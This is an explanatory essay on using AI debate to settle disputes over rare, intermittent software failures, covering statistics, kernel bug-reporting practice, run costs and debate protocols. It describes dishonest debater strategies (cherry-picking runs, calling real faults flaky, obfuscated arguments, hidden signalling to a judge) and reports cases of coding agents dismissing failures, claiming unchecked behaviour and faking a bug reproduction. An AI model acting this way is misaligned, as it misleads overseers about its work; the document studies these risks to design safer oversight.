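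E-values are also easy to combine. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) notes that the product of independent e-values is another e-value, and so is the average of any two e-values, independent or not. If the judge gets an e-value of 4 on one machine and 6 on another, and the two sets of runs are independent, the combined e-value is 24. If the same network outage could have affected both machines, the judge should use the average, 5.

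### Many allegations and many tests

If a challenger makes enough false allegations, the judge will eventually accept one by chance. When the judge tests 20 of them, with independent tests and a 5% risk of wrongly accepting each one, there is a 64% chance of accepting at least one.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the allegations. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) gives the rule that a risk of α requires an e-value of at least 1/α. With 20 allegations, each gets a risk of 0.25% and needs an e-value of 400. A single failure of the queue gives an e-value of at most 50, so the challenger would need two failures within about 3,700 runs.

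The challenger can avoid much of this penalty by saying in advance which allegation is strongest. It could assign a 4% risk to the queue's lost update and divide the remaining 1% among the other 19 allegations. The lost update then needs an e-value of only 25, so one failure within the first 1,415 runs is enough.

A similar problem arises if the challenger can cite a failure in any of many tests. Suppose the queue belongs to a project with 1,000 tests, and each test fails once in 100,000 runs for unrelated reasons. At least one test will then fail in about 1% of full runs, even if the queue is sound. If any failing test counts, a failure favours the challenger by only 1.05 to 1, compared with 50 to 1 for a failure in the test the challenger named beforehand.

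### Who has to produce the evidence

A strict rule would make the challenger reproduce the failure on the judge's machine or lose the debate. The defender would not have to disprove every suspicion, which passing runs can't do anyway, and the challenger could not win with only a plausible story. But the challenger would also lose when the failure is real and hard to repeat. Leal and colleagues, for example, failed to reproduce about half of the genuine flaky tests that they reran.

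The opposite rule would make the defender show that the patch is safe once the challenger has described a plausible mechanism, such as two threads reading the same slot number. The defender wrote the patch, so it can often supply evidence easily, for example by adding logging. The rule also makes sense if a mistake would mostly harm other people. However, an AI system can very easily produce plausible mechanisms, most of which don't turn out to be real problems, so a defender who can't prove the patch is safe might never win.

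The burden could also shift in stages. The challenger would begin with a testable allegation and some support for it, such as a log or a named interleaving that the judge can try to force. The defender would then have to answer that specific point, perhaps by identifying the instruction that prevents the interleaving. If the dispute continued, the judge would run the test up to an agreed limit. This seems the best rule for the queue, because each side has to provide the evidence it can get most easily. Its main drawback is that the debaters may argue about whether the burden has shifted.

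### How Linux developers treat reports without a reproducer

Linux kernel developers have long faced this problem. Google's syzbot continuously tests the kernel with automatically generated programs and emails the developers about crashes. It has reported more than 13,500 bugs since 2017, according to *Syzbot BoF (2025)* by Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues. It also tries to supply a reproducer, a program that triggers the crash again. According to Google's *syzbot* documentation, this sometimes fails because the crash depends on a subtle race, on conditions that built up over time or on a coincidence.

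Bai, She and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that 26.7% of 6,946 fixed syzbot bugs had no reproducer. The share was 44.7% for concurrency bugs and 22.4% for the rest. Under the strict rule of dismissing reports without a reproducer, developers would have rejected more than a quarter of these real bugs. The share among all real bugs is probably higher, since developers are much less likely to fix a bug without a reproducer, according to Google's advice on reporting kernel bugs. Even so, Vyukov (2018), in *Re: syzbot dashboard*, estimated that about two thirds of reports without a reproducer were fixable.

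A clear mechanism can apparently make up for a missing reproducer. Data races almost never had one, yet they had the shortest median time from first crash to fix, at 15 days compared with 35 for all bugs. Bai and colleagues describe the symptoms of data races as sharp and local, which probably makes the cause easier to find. Hangs, whose symptoms often appear far from their cause, took a median of 111 days. syzbot's networking report for July 2026 lists an open bug in which part of the kernel had hung 937 times. Few people would doubt that this failure is real, though developers still have no reproducer for it.

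The rules for reports from AI systems are stricter. In a May proposal for the kernel's documentation, Tarreau (2026) wrote that developers should seriously question a report if the AI tool can't produce a working reproducer. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidance requires an AI assistant to try to produce a reproducer for any nontrivial bug and to say so if it fails. Maintainers, the developers responsible for parts of the kernel, may then ignore the report.

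In *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared how maintainers respond to different kinds of evidence. They started with Sashiko, an AI system that reviews kernel patches and describes suspected bugs in words. Their own system, ReproCue, tries to turn such a description into a working reproducer. It succeeded for 49 of 100 recent reports, and each attempt cost 21 cents and took 73 minutes on average.

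| Source of the report | Evidence | Reports that got a reply | Bugs that maintainers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sashiko | Written explanation | 21.2% | 9.3% |
| syzbot | Observed crash, often with a reproducer | 19.5% | 16.4% |
| ReproCue | Reproducer that matches Sashiko's explanation | 71.4% | 69.4% |

This comparison exaggerates how persuasive a reproducer is. ReproCue can normally write a matching reproducer only if the bug exists, so most of Sashiko's false reports never reach a maintainer.

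Failure to write a reproducer is only moderate evidence against a report. When Wu and colleagues tried ReproCue on 100 known bugs, it produced a matching reproducer for 64. If a false report never leads to a matching reproducer, a failed attempt is about 2.8 times as probable for a false report as for a true one (1/0.36). The ratio is probably lower for races, because all 100 known bugs had a confirmed trigger. An existing reproducer can also fail to trigger its bug. *ARVO* (2024) describes a test of 100 syzbot reports with reproducers, 20 of which ran without causing a crash, typically because the bug was a race.

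Maintainers who ignore reports without a reproducer are therefore saving time, and their silence is little evidence that the bugs don't exist.

### Who pays for the runs

Kernel developers argued about these resource demands in July 2026. Tetsuo Handa wanted syzbot to run the kernel with extra diagnostic code to investigate bugs that had no reliable reproducer. In *Re: Policy regarding linux-next only changes*, Handa (2026) reported that this approach had already led to ten patches for one such bug. But it takes a lot of computing. Handa said a three-hour trial on eight virtual machines was far too short, because one earlier failure had taken syzbot more than a month to trigger.

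Theodore Tso (2026), a kernel maintainer, replied in the same discussion that this was a "cost allocation problem". In his view, people who ask maintainers to pursue a bug the maintainers consider unimportant are passing their own costs on to them. Most syzbot bugs he sees require administrator rights or a deliberately corrupted disk, so he gives them low priority. Handa objected that a minor bug in one part of the kernel can prevent syzbot from finding serious bugs elsewhere.

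A debate needs a rule about who pays for test runs. If the judge pays for every run, a challenger can allege a failure rate of one in a million and demand about 35 days of testing at one second per run. If the challenger pays for everything, it may not report rare faults, even in a payment system where they matter a great deal. A reasonable compromise is for the challenger to pay for finding the failure and the judge to pay for a fixed number of confirming runs. Either debater could then buy more runs and get the money back if the result supports its claim. The rule matters more when each run is expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that 5,000 runs of a complex AI agent would cost between $25,000 and $75,000.

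### When the evidence stays inconclusive

Suppose the judge can run the patched queue only 3,000 times, and every run passes. The likelihood ratio then favours the defender by about 4 to 1, well short of the 19 to 1 that Wald's test requires. Bhardwaj's AgentAssay has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results that fall between pass and fail. The judge should likewise abstain and report the likelihood ratio instead of naming whichever side is slightly ahead as the winner.

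The probability that the challenger is right has fallen from 10% to about 2.5%. If using a faulty patch would cause $1 million in harm and rejecting a sound one would cause $10,000, this is above the 1% threshold, and the company should keep the old queue or try the patch on a small amount of unimportant work. If the harms are equal, it should use the patch.

Abstaining causes more difficulty when the verdict also determines a reward for training the debaters. Suppose the judge always makes 100 runs, and the challenger gains 1 point if an item disappears and loses 0.1 if none does. A challenger who is certain of a real 1-in-2,000 fault can expect to score

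0.049 × 1 − 0.951 × 0.1 ≈ −0.046

Training with this reward would teach the challenger not to mention the fault. Giving both debaters zero when the evidence is inconclusive removes that penalty, but lets the challenger invent rare failures at no risk. It would also give a debater who is about to lose a reason to keep the evidence unclear.

Random audits might solve much of this problem, though this is an untested suggestion. The judge could choose one in ten inconclusive debates at random, continue the runs until Wald's test gives a verdict, and multiply the reward for that debate by ten. On average, the debaters would receive the same reward as if the judge had tested every case fully, for about a tenth of the extra runs. The debaters must not be able to predict which debates the judge will audit. Their rewards would also vary more from one debate to the next, which tends to slow training.

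Audits can't help when the failure rate is so low that the judge doesn't have the resources for even one full test. It would be safer to leave such debates out of training and to give less weight to debaters' claims about such failures, since no reward has ever depended on whether those claims were right.

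## How a dishonest debater can exploit nondeterminism

Burden-of-proof rules do little good if a debater can choose which runs the judge sees. When a failure is intermittent, a dishonest challenger can present an accident as a fault, and a dishonest defender can do the reverse. Most of these strategies are hypothetical, since researchers have hardly tested debaters on rare software failures. But some coding agents have made similar false or unchecked claims in ordinary work outside debates.

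### What a challenger can do

A challenger with no evidence can allege a failure too rare to test. If the judge can do only 6,000 runs, the challenger can say that the queue fails once in 50,000 runs, and 6,000 clean runs will be only weak evidence against the claim. The judge can make this harder by asking for the alleged rate before announcing how many runs it can do, though a debater could learn the usual number over many training debates. The judge can also refuse to rule on rates it can't test, but then an honest challenger with a real 1-in-50,000 fault gets no verdict unless it can supply a schedule or recording that produces the failure on demand.

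A dishonest challenger can also test a correct queue repeatedly until a run fails, then show the judge only that run. Suppose crashes unrelated to the queue make the test fail once in 100,000 runs on average. A challenger who makes 300,000 runs, which takes three and a half days at one second each, has a 95% chance of getting at least one failure.

The log of that failure looks the same however many runs came before it, but the failure is much weaker evidence if it took many runs to produce. With the failure rates from the burden-of-proof example, if the challenger announces a single run and it fails, the likelihood ratio is 50 to 1 in the challenger's favour. If the judge learns only that at least one of 300,000 runs failed, the ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05 to 1. The judge should therefore count only its own runs and runs that the challenger announced before starting them.

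Choosing one run out of many is harmless if the challenger claims only that the queue *can* lose an item and the judge can replay the run. It misleads the judge if the challenger offers the run as evidence of a failure rate, or if nobody can replay it.

A challenger can also search for a bad machine. If one processor in 1,000 silently corrupts data, a challenger with 1,000 servers has a 63% chance of owning at least one such processor, and can blame the patch for the errors that processor causes. Running both versions of the queue on several machines usually shows that the errors come from a particular machine, but it takes several times as many runs. The judge may still be unable to tell whether that machine is defective or has a rare but legitimate setting that exposes a real fault.

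### What a defender can do

A defender can repeat a failed test until it passes and report only the pass. A test that fails half the time passes at least once in three tries with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. For the queue, one rerun nearly always produces a pass.

Many development teams use a similar rule to avoid chasing false alarms. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) describes the version used in Chromium, the open-source browser project. When a test fails, the system reruns it up to five times. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky and doesn't let it block the new code. A fault that makes a test fail half the time would get through 98.4% of the time (1 − 0.5⁶).

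The remedy is to count every run. With the failure rates assumed for the queue, it takes about 8,000 passes to offset the evidence from one failure, so a defender who responds to a failure with three passes barely weakens that evidence. Counting every run requires no extra computing, but it works only if the judge learns of the failed runs.

A defender can also admit the failure but blame it on a flaky test, even though a race condition in the product can make a correct test flaky.

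Haben and colleagues measured how misleading the label "flaky" can be by applying methods for predicting flaky tests to 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds. When these methods labelled a test flaky, they were right 99.2% of the time. Yet a developer who dismissed failures from those tests would have missed 76.2% of the failures that revealed real faults.

Both figures can be true because flaky failures far outnumber real faults. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 failures are flaky and 100 reveal faults. If a method labels 9,742 of the flaky failures and 76 of the fault-revealing ones as flaky, then 9,742 of its 9,818 "flaky" labels are correct, or 99.2%.

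Tests that were flaky at some other time caught more than a third of the real faults, so a test's record of flakiness is a poor reason to dismiss its latest failure. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) also shifts the focus from the test's code to whether a particular failure is flaky. The Chromium figures may understate the danger of dismissing real races, because Haben and colleagues counted a failure as a real fault only if every rerun also failed. A test that failed because of a race in the browser itself would usually pass at least one rerun, so the failure would count as flaky.

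A defender who blames flakiness should therefore have to name a cause the judge can test. If the defender says the test was already unreliable, the judge can compare the old and patched queues as before, which takes nearly six hours for 10,000 runs of each. But if both versions fail, they may share an older fault.

Finally, a defender can report every run accurately but test only where the fault can't occur, such as on an idle machine or with too few threads. To prevent this, the debaters can agree on a list of permitted configurations, and the judge can pick one at random for each run. If the queue fails once in 2,000 runs on just one of ten configurations, its average failure rate is 1 in 20,000. The judge then needs about 60,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, ten times as many as before.

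### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | Cost for the queue | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The judge makes the runs | About 100 minutes for 5,990 runs | The judge's machine may lack the conditions that the fault needs |
| The debaters fix the conditions and number of runs beforehand | Little computing, but neither side can easily use what it learns later | A debater may already know from private tests which conditions favour it |
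| The judge gets a log of every run | Storage, and a testing service that neither debater controls | Private runs never enter the log |
| Neither side chooses the random seeds | A deterministic scheduler and an agreed pool of seeds | The seeds don't control every source of variation, and the result is weak evidence about ordinary use |

A log kept by a debater is hard to trust, because the judge can't see what is missing. The judge can make both debaters use a testing service that numbers each run when it starts and saves the result automatically. Cancelled runs must stay in the log, or a debater could hide a run that was going badly by cancelling it.

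Fixing the conditions beforehand can hurt an honest challenger who discovers halfway through that the failure occurs only under different conditions. The judge could allow the change but treat it as a new allegation. The earlier runs would stay on the record, and the new allegation would need stronger evidence, just as if the challenger had made several allegations at the start.

The debaters can draw a seed fairly by each supplying a random number, as they do when debating a computation that involves chance. Each first sends the judge a hash of its number combined with a long random code, which commits it to the number without revealing it. Once both hashes have arrived, the debaters reveal their numbers and codes, and the judge adds the numbers, divides the sum by the size of the seed pool and uses the remainder as the seed. A debater that has seen the other's number might refuse to reveal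 its own, so the judge should treat a refusal as a loss.

### What coding agents have done

There appears to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a coding agent dismissed a failure as flaky and someone later traced it to a real fault. The closest evidence concerns agents that called failures unrelated to their work.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested ten coding agents on 73 tasks, each building one software feature in 2 to 10 stages. The agents could write and run their own tests but never saw the results of the hidden tests that graded them. In 367 stages, an agent stopped even though its last test had failed. In 321 of these (87.5%), it said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had checked this by running the same test on the code it started with only 23 times.

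Some of these explanations may have been right. Of the 367 stages, 45.2% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, not much below the 52.7% for stages where the agent's last test had passed. But at least 155 of the 321 stages with a dismissed failure must have failed the hidden tests. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the dismissed failure and the hidden-test failure had the same cause.

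An agent can also be right that a failure already existed and still be responsible for it. After the first stage, each agent started from code it had written. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed its earlier mistake. In a debate, the old version used for comparison should therefore be one the defender has never changed.

Models have also reported nondeterministic behaviour they never checked for. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 886 staff sessions with a near-final version of Claude Mythos 5. In one session, the model reported that a program's choice between users' credentials was "indeterminate", so one customer's requests might use another's credentials. The session it had opened to investigate contained no activity. When the user questioned the report, the model conceded that the word "implies we observed nondeterminism,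 when the truth is we never looked".

The same review describes a model monitoring a software release. The model checked for only one type of error but reported that there were no errors. It later estimated that the problem had affected 37,000 to 54,000 requests, when the true number was about a million. A complete log would have helped the user only if they had looked beyond the model's summary.

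Dan Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes a fabricated bug reproduction. He asked OpenAI's Codex to find the change that introduced a bug in a user interface. Codex produced a convincing video in which the feature worked before a certain change and failed after it. When Luu tried both versions by hand, he found the video came from an artificial browser environment Codex built to fake the bug. He reports that having independent agents repeatedly check an alleged reproduction substantially reduces false positives, though he gives no figures.

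These cases show that models make false claims about tests, but none involved a debater trying to win. We also can't infer from them how often a trained debater would use such claims deliberately.

### Agreement without evidence

A real fault can also go unreported because two models agree too easily. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) had one instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 review code changes and another criticise the review, until they agreed or had completed five rounds. In one case, the reviewer approved the code and the critic raised a problem that Qiu and Gill later confirmed was real. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left the problem out. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus.

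Qiu and Gill scored reviews of 100 real code changes against human reviewers' comments, using F1, which falls if a review misses comments or adds spurious ones. A reviewer paired with a critic scored 0.457, below the 0.495 of a single reviewer with no critic. Qiu and Gill then required the critic to say whether it could cite code for an objection. If it couldn't, the reviewer had to cite code that either confirmed the problem or ruled it out. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods they compared. However, they tested the new rules on the same 100 changes that had exposed the original weakness, so the gain might be smaller on other changes.

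Debaters in a zero-sum game have less reason to give in than two models told to reach agreement. The risk of giving in is greater if the critic may side with the defender, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. In those experiments, debate helped only when the judge checked the critic's statements.

A similar rule for the queue would stop a defender from ending the discussion by calling the failure flaky. It also protects an honest challenger who has seen a failure but can't point to the faulty line, because the defender must then find the code that settles the matter. But the code may not settle the matter if the failure depends on a processor or a remote server.

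### A flaw that neither side can find

Some dishonest arguments survive even when every log is complete, because nobody can find the wrong step. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but they don't know its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number, a problem so hard that RSA encryption relies on it.

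A rare failure gives a defender the same opportunity. Suppose the challenger has seen the queue lose an item but has no recording of the run. The defender divides all possible thread schedules into groups and claims, for each group, that it contains no failure. The challenger knows that one of these claims is false but would need a very long search to find out which.

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the need to find the false statement:

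1. The prover makes a claim and divides it into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
4. The debaters divide that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach a question that the judge can answer directly.

The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, with larger rewards for larger errors. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If this happens again at the next level, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw.

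Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average gain in this way without using much more computing power than the prover. The required computing power grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so that number must stay small. The theorem is about ideal debaters, and they have not yet tested it by training language models.

### Whether a rare failure is stable enough

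An honest prover is guaranteed a reward only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when errors change each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. When ρ is low, small errors rarely change the conclusion.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning the majority takes errors in a quarter of those favourable studies. If the errors fall on a random quarter, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to change, so ρ is 4.

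The honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks by a factor of ρ at each level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that it takes on the order of ρ^L debates to get a useful training signal, where L is the number of levels. (They corrected the definition of stability in July 2026, after finding that an error in the original version had affected their main theorem.)

The paper doesn't apply the requirement to rare software failures, but its definition implies that the requirement is much easier to meet for a verdict that the queue is faulty than for a verdict that the queue is sound. A challenger with a replayable failure needs only one subclaim, such as "seed 4,217 loses an item". The conclusion is wrong only if that subclaim is wrong, so ρ is 1, however rarely the failure occurs.

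A defender who claims that none of 1,048,576 seeds fails is in a much worse position. If the defender splits the seeds into two halves, an error about either half would overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 2. With 20 rounds of halving, a useful training signal would take about 2²⁰ (a million) debates, so the protocol is no more efficient than running every seed. Splitting the seeds into more groups each round reduces the number of rounds but raises ρ, and the total number of debates stays the same.

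A threshold doesn't help the defender much. Suppose the defender claims that fewer than 262 of the seeds fail. If the queue is sound, 262 false failures would make this claim look false. Spread at random over all the seeds, those errors change each answer with a probability of only about 1 in 4,000, so ρ is about 4,000. If 524 seeds fail, the claim is false, and making it look true takes errors on about half of those seeds, so ρ is only about 2.

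The protocol tends to reject unstable arguments. The estimator can still beat a dishonest prover, but an honest defender may also lose, even though its queue is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for claims that depend precisely on every step. For the queue, that would mean arguing from the code instead of from a long list of passing seeds.

The protocol also assumes that the judge's final questions have fixed answers, as "Does seed 4,217 lose an item?" does if the scheduler is deterministic. The theorem doesn't cover failures that nobody can replay, because a question like "Will the next ordinary run lose an item?" has no fixed answer.

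### Influencing the judge with accurate reports

A debater can also mislead without making a false claim or causing a wrong verdict. For example, Holland and colleagues found in September 2026 that a debater can pass on unrelated information through errors the judge tolerates. In their imagined debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, one debater can prove that it is while choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was to blame, which the judge never asked about.

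In the mathematical version, which uses the debate protocol for computations that involve chance, the debater estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ to signal one answer to the hidden question or subtracts Δ to signal the other. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where 1/(4d) is the error the judge tolerates, the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. Over T steps, the information about the hidden question in the judge's record grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the record gives the answer away.

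In that protocol d is at least 150, so Δ must be below 1 in 2,400, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, but this suggests that a debate of a few hundred steps would reveal very little through biased numbers alone. A debater arguing in words has far more freedom, because it can choose which true statements to make and in what order. For example, the defender of the queue could report every run accurately but dwell on those that make a particular processor look unreliable.

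Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent object to the average error over the last W steps, as well as to a single large error. A debater that persistently adds a bias of at least 1/(d√W) then wins at most 1 time in 150, while an unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. The guarantee covers biases below 1/(16d) only if W is greater than 256, and the judge has to do more work as W grows. The check also detects only a steady drift in the numbers, so it would not stop a debater from selectively presenting true statements.
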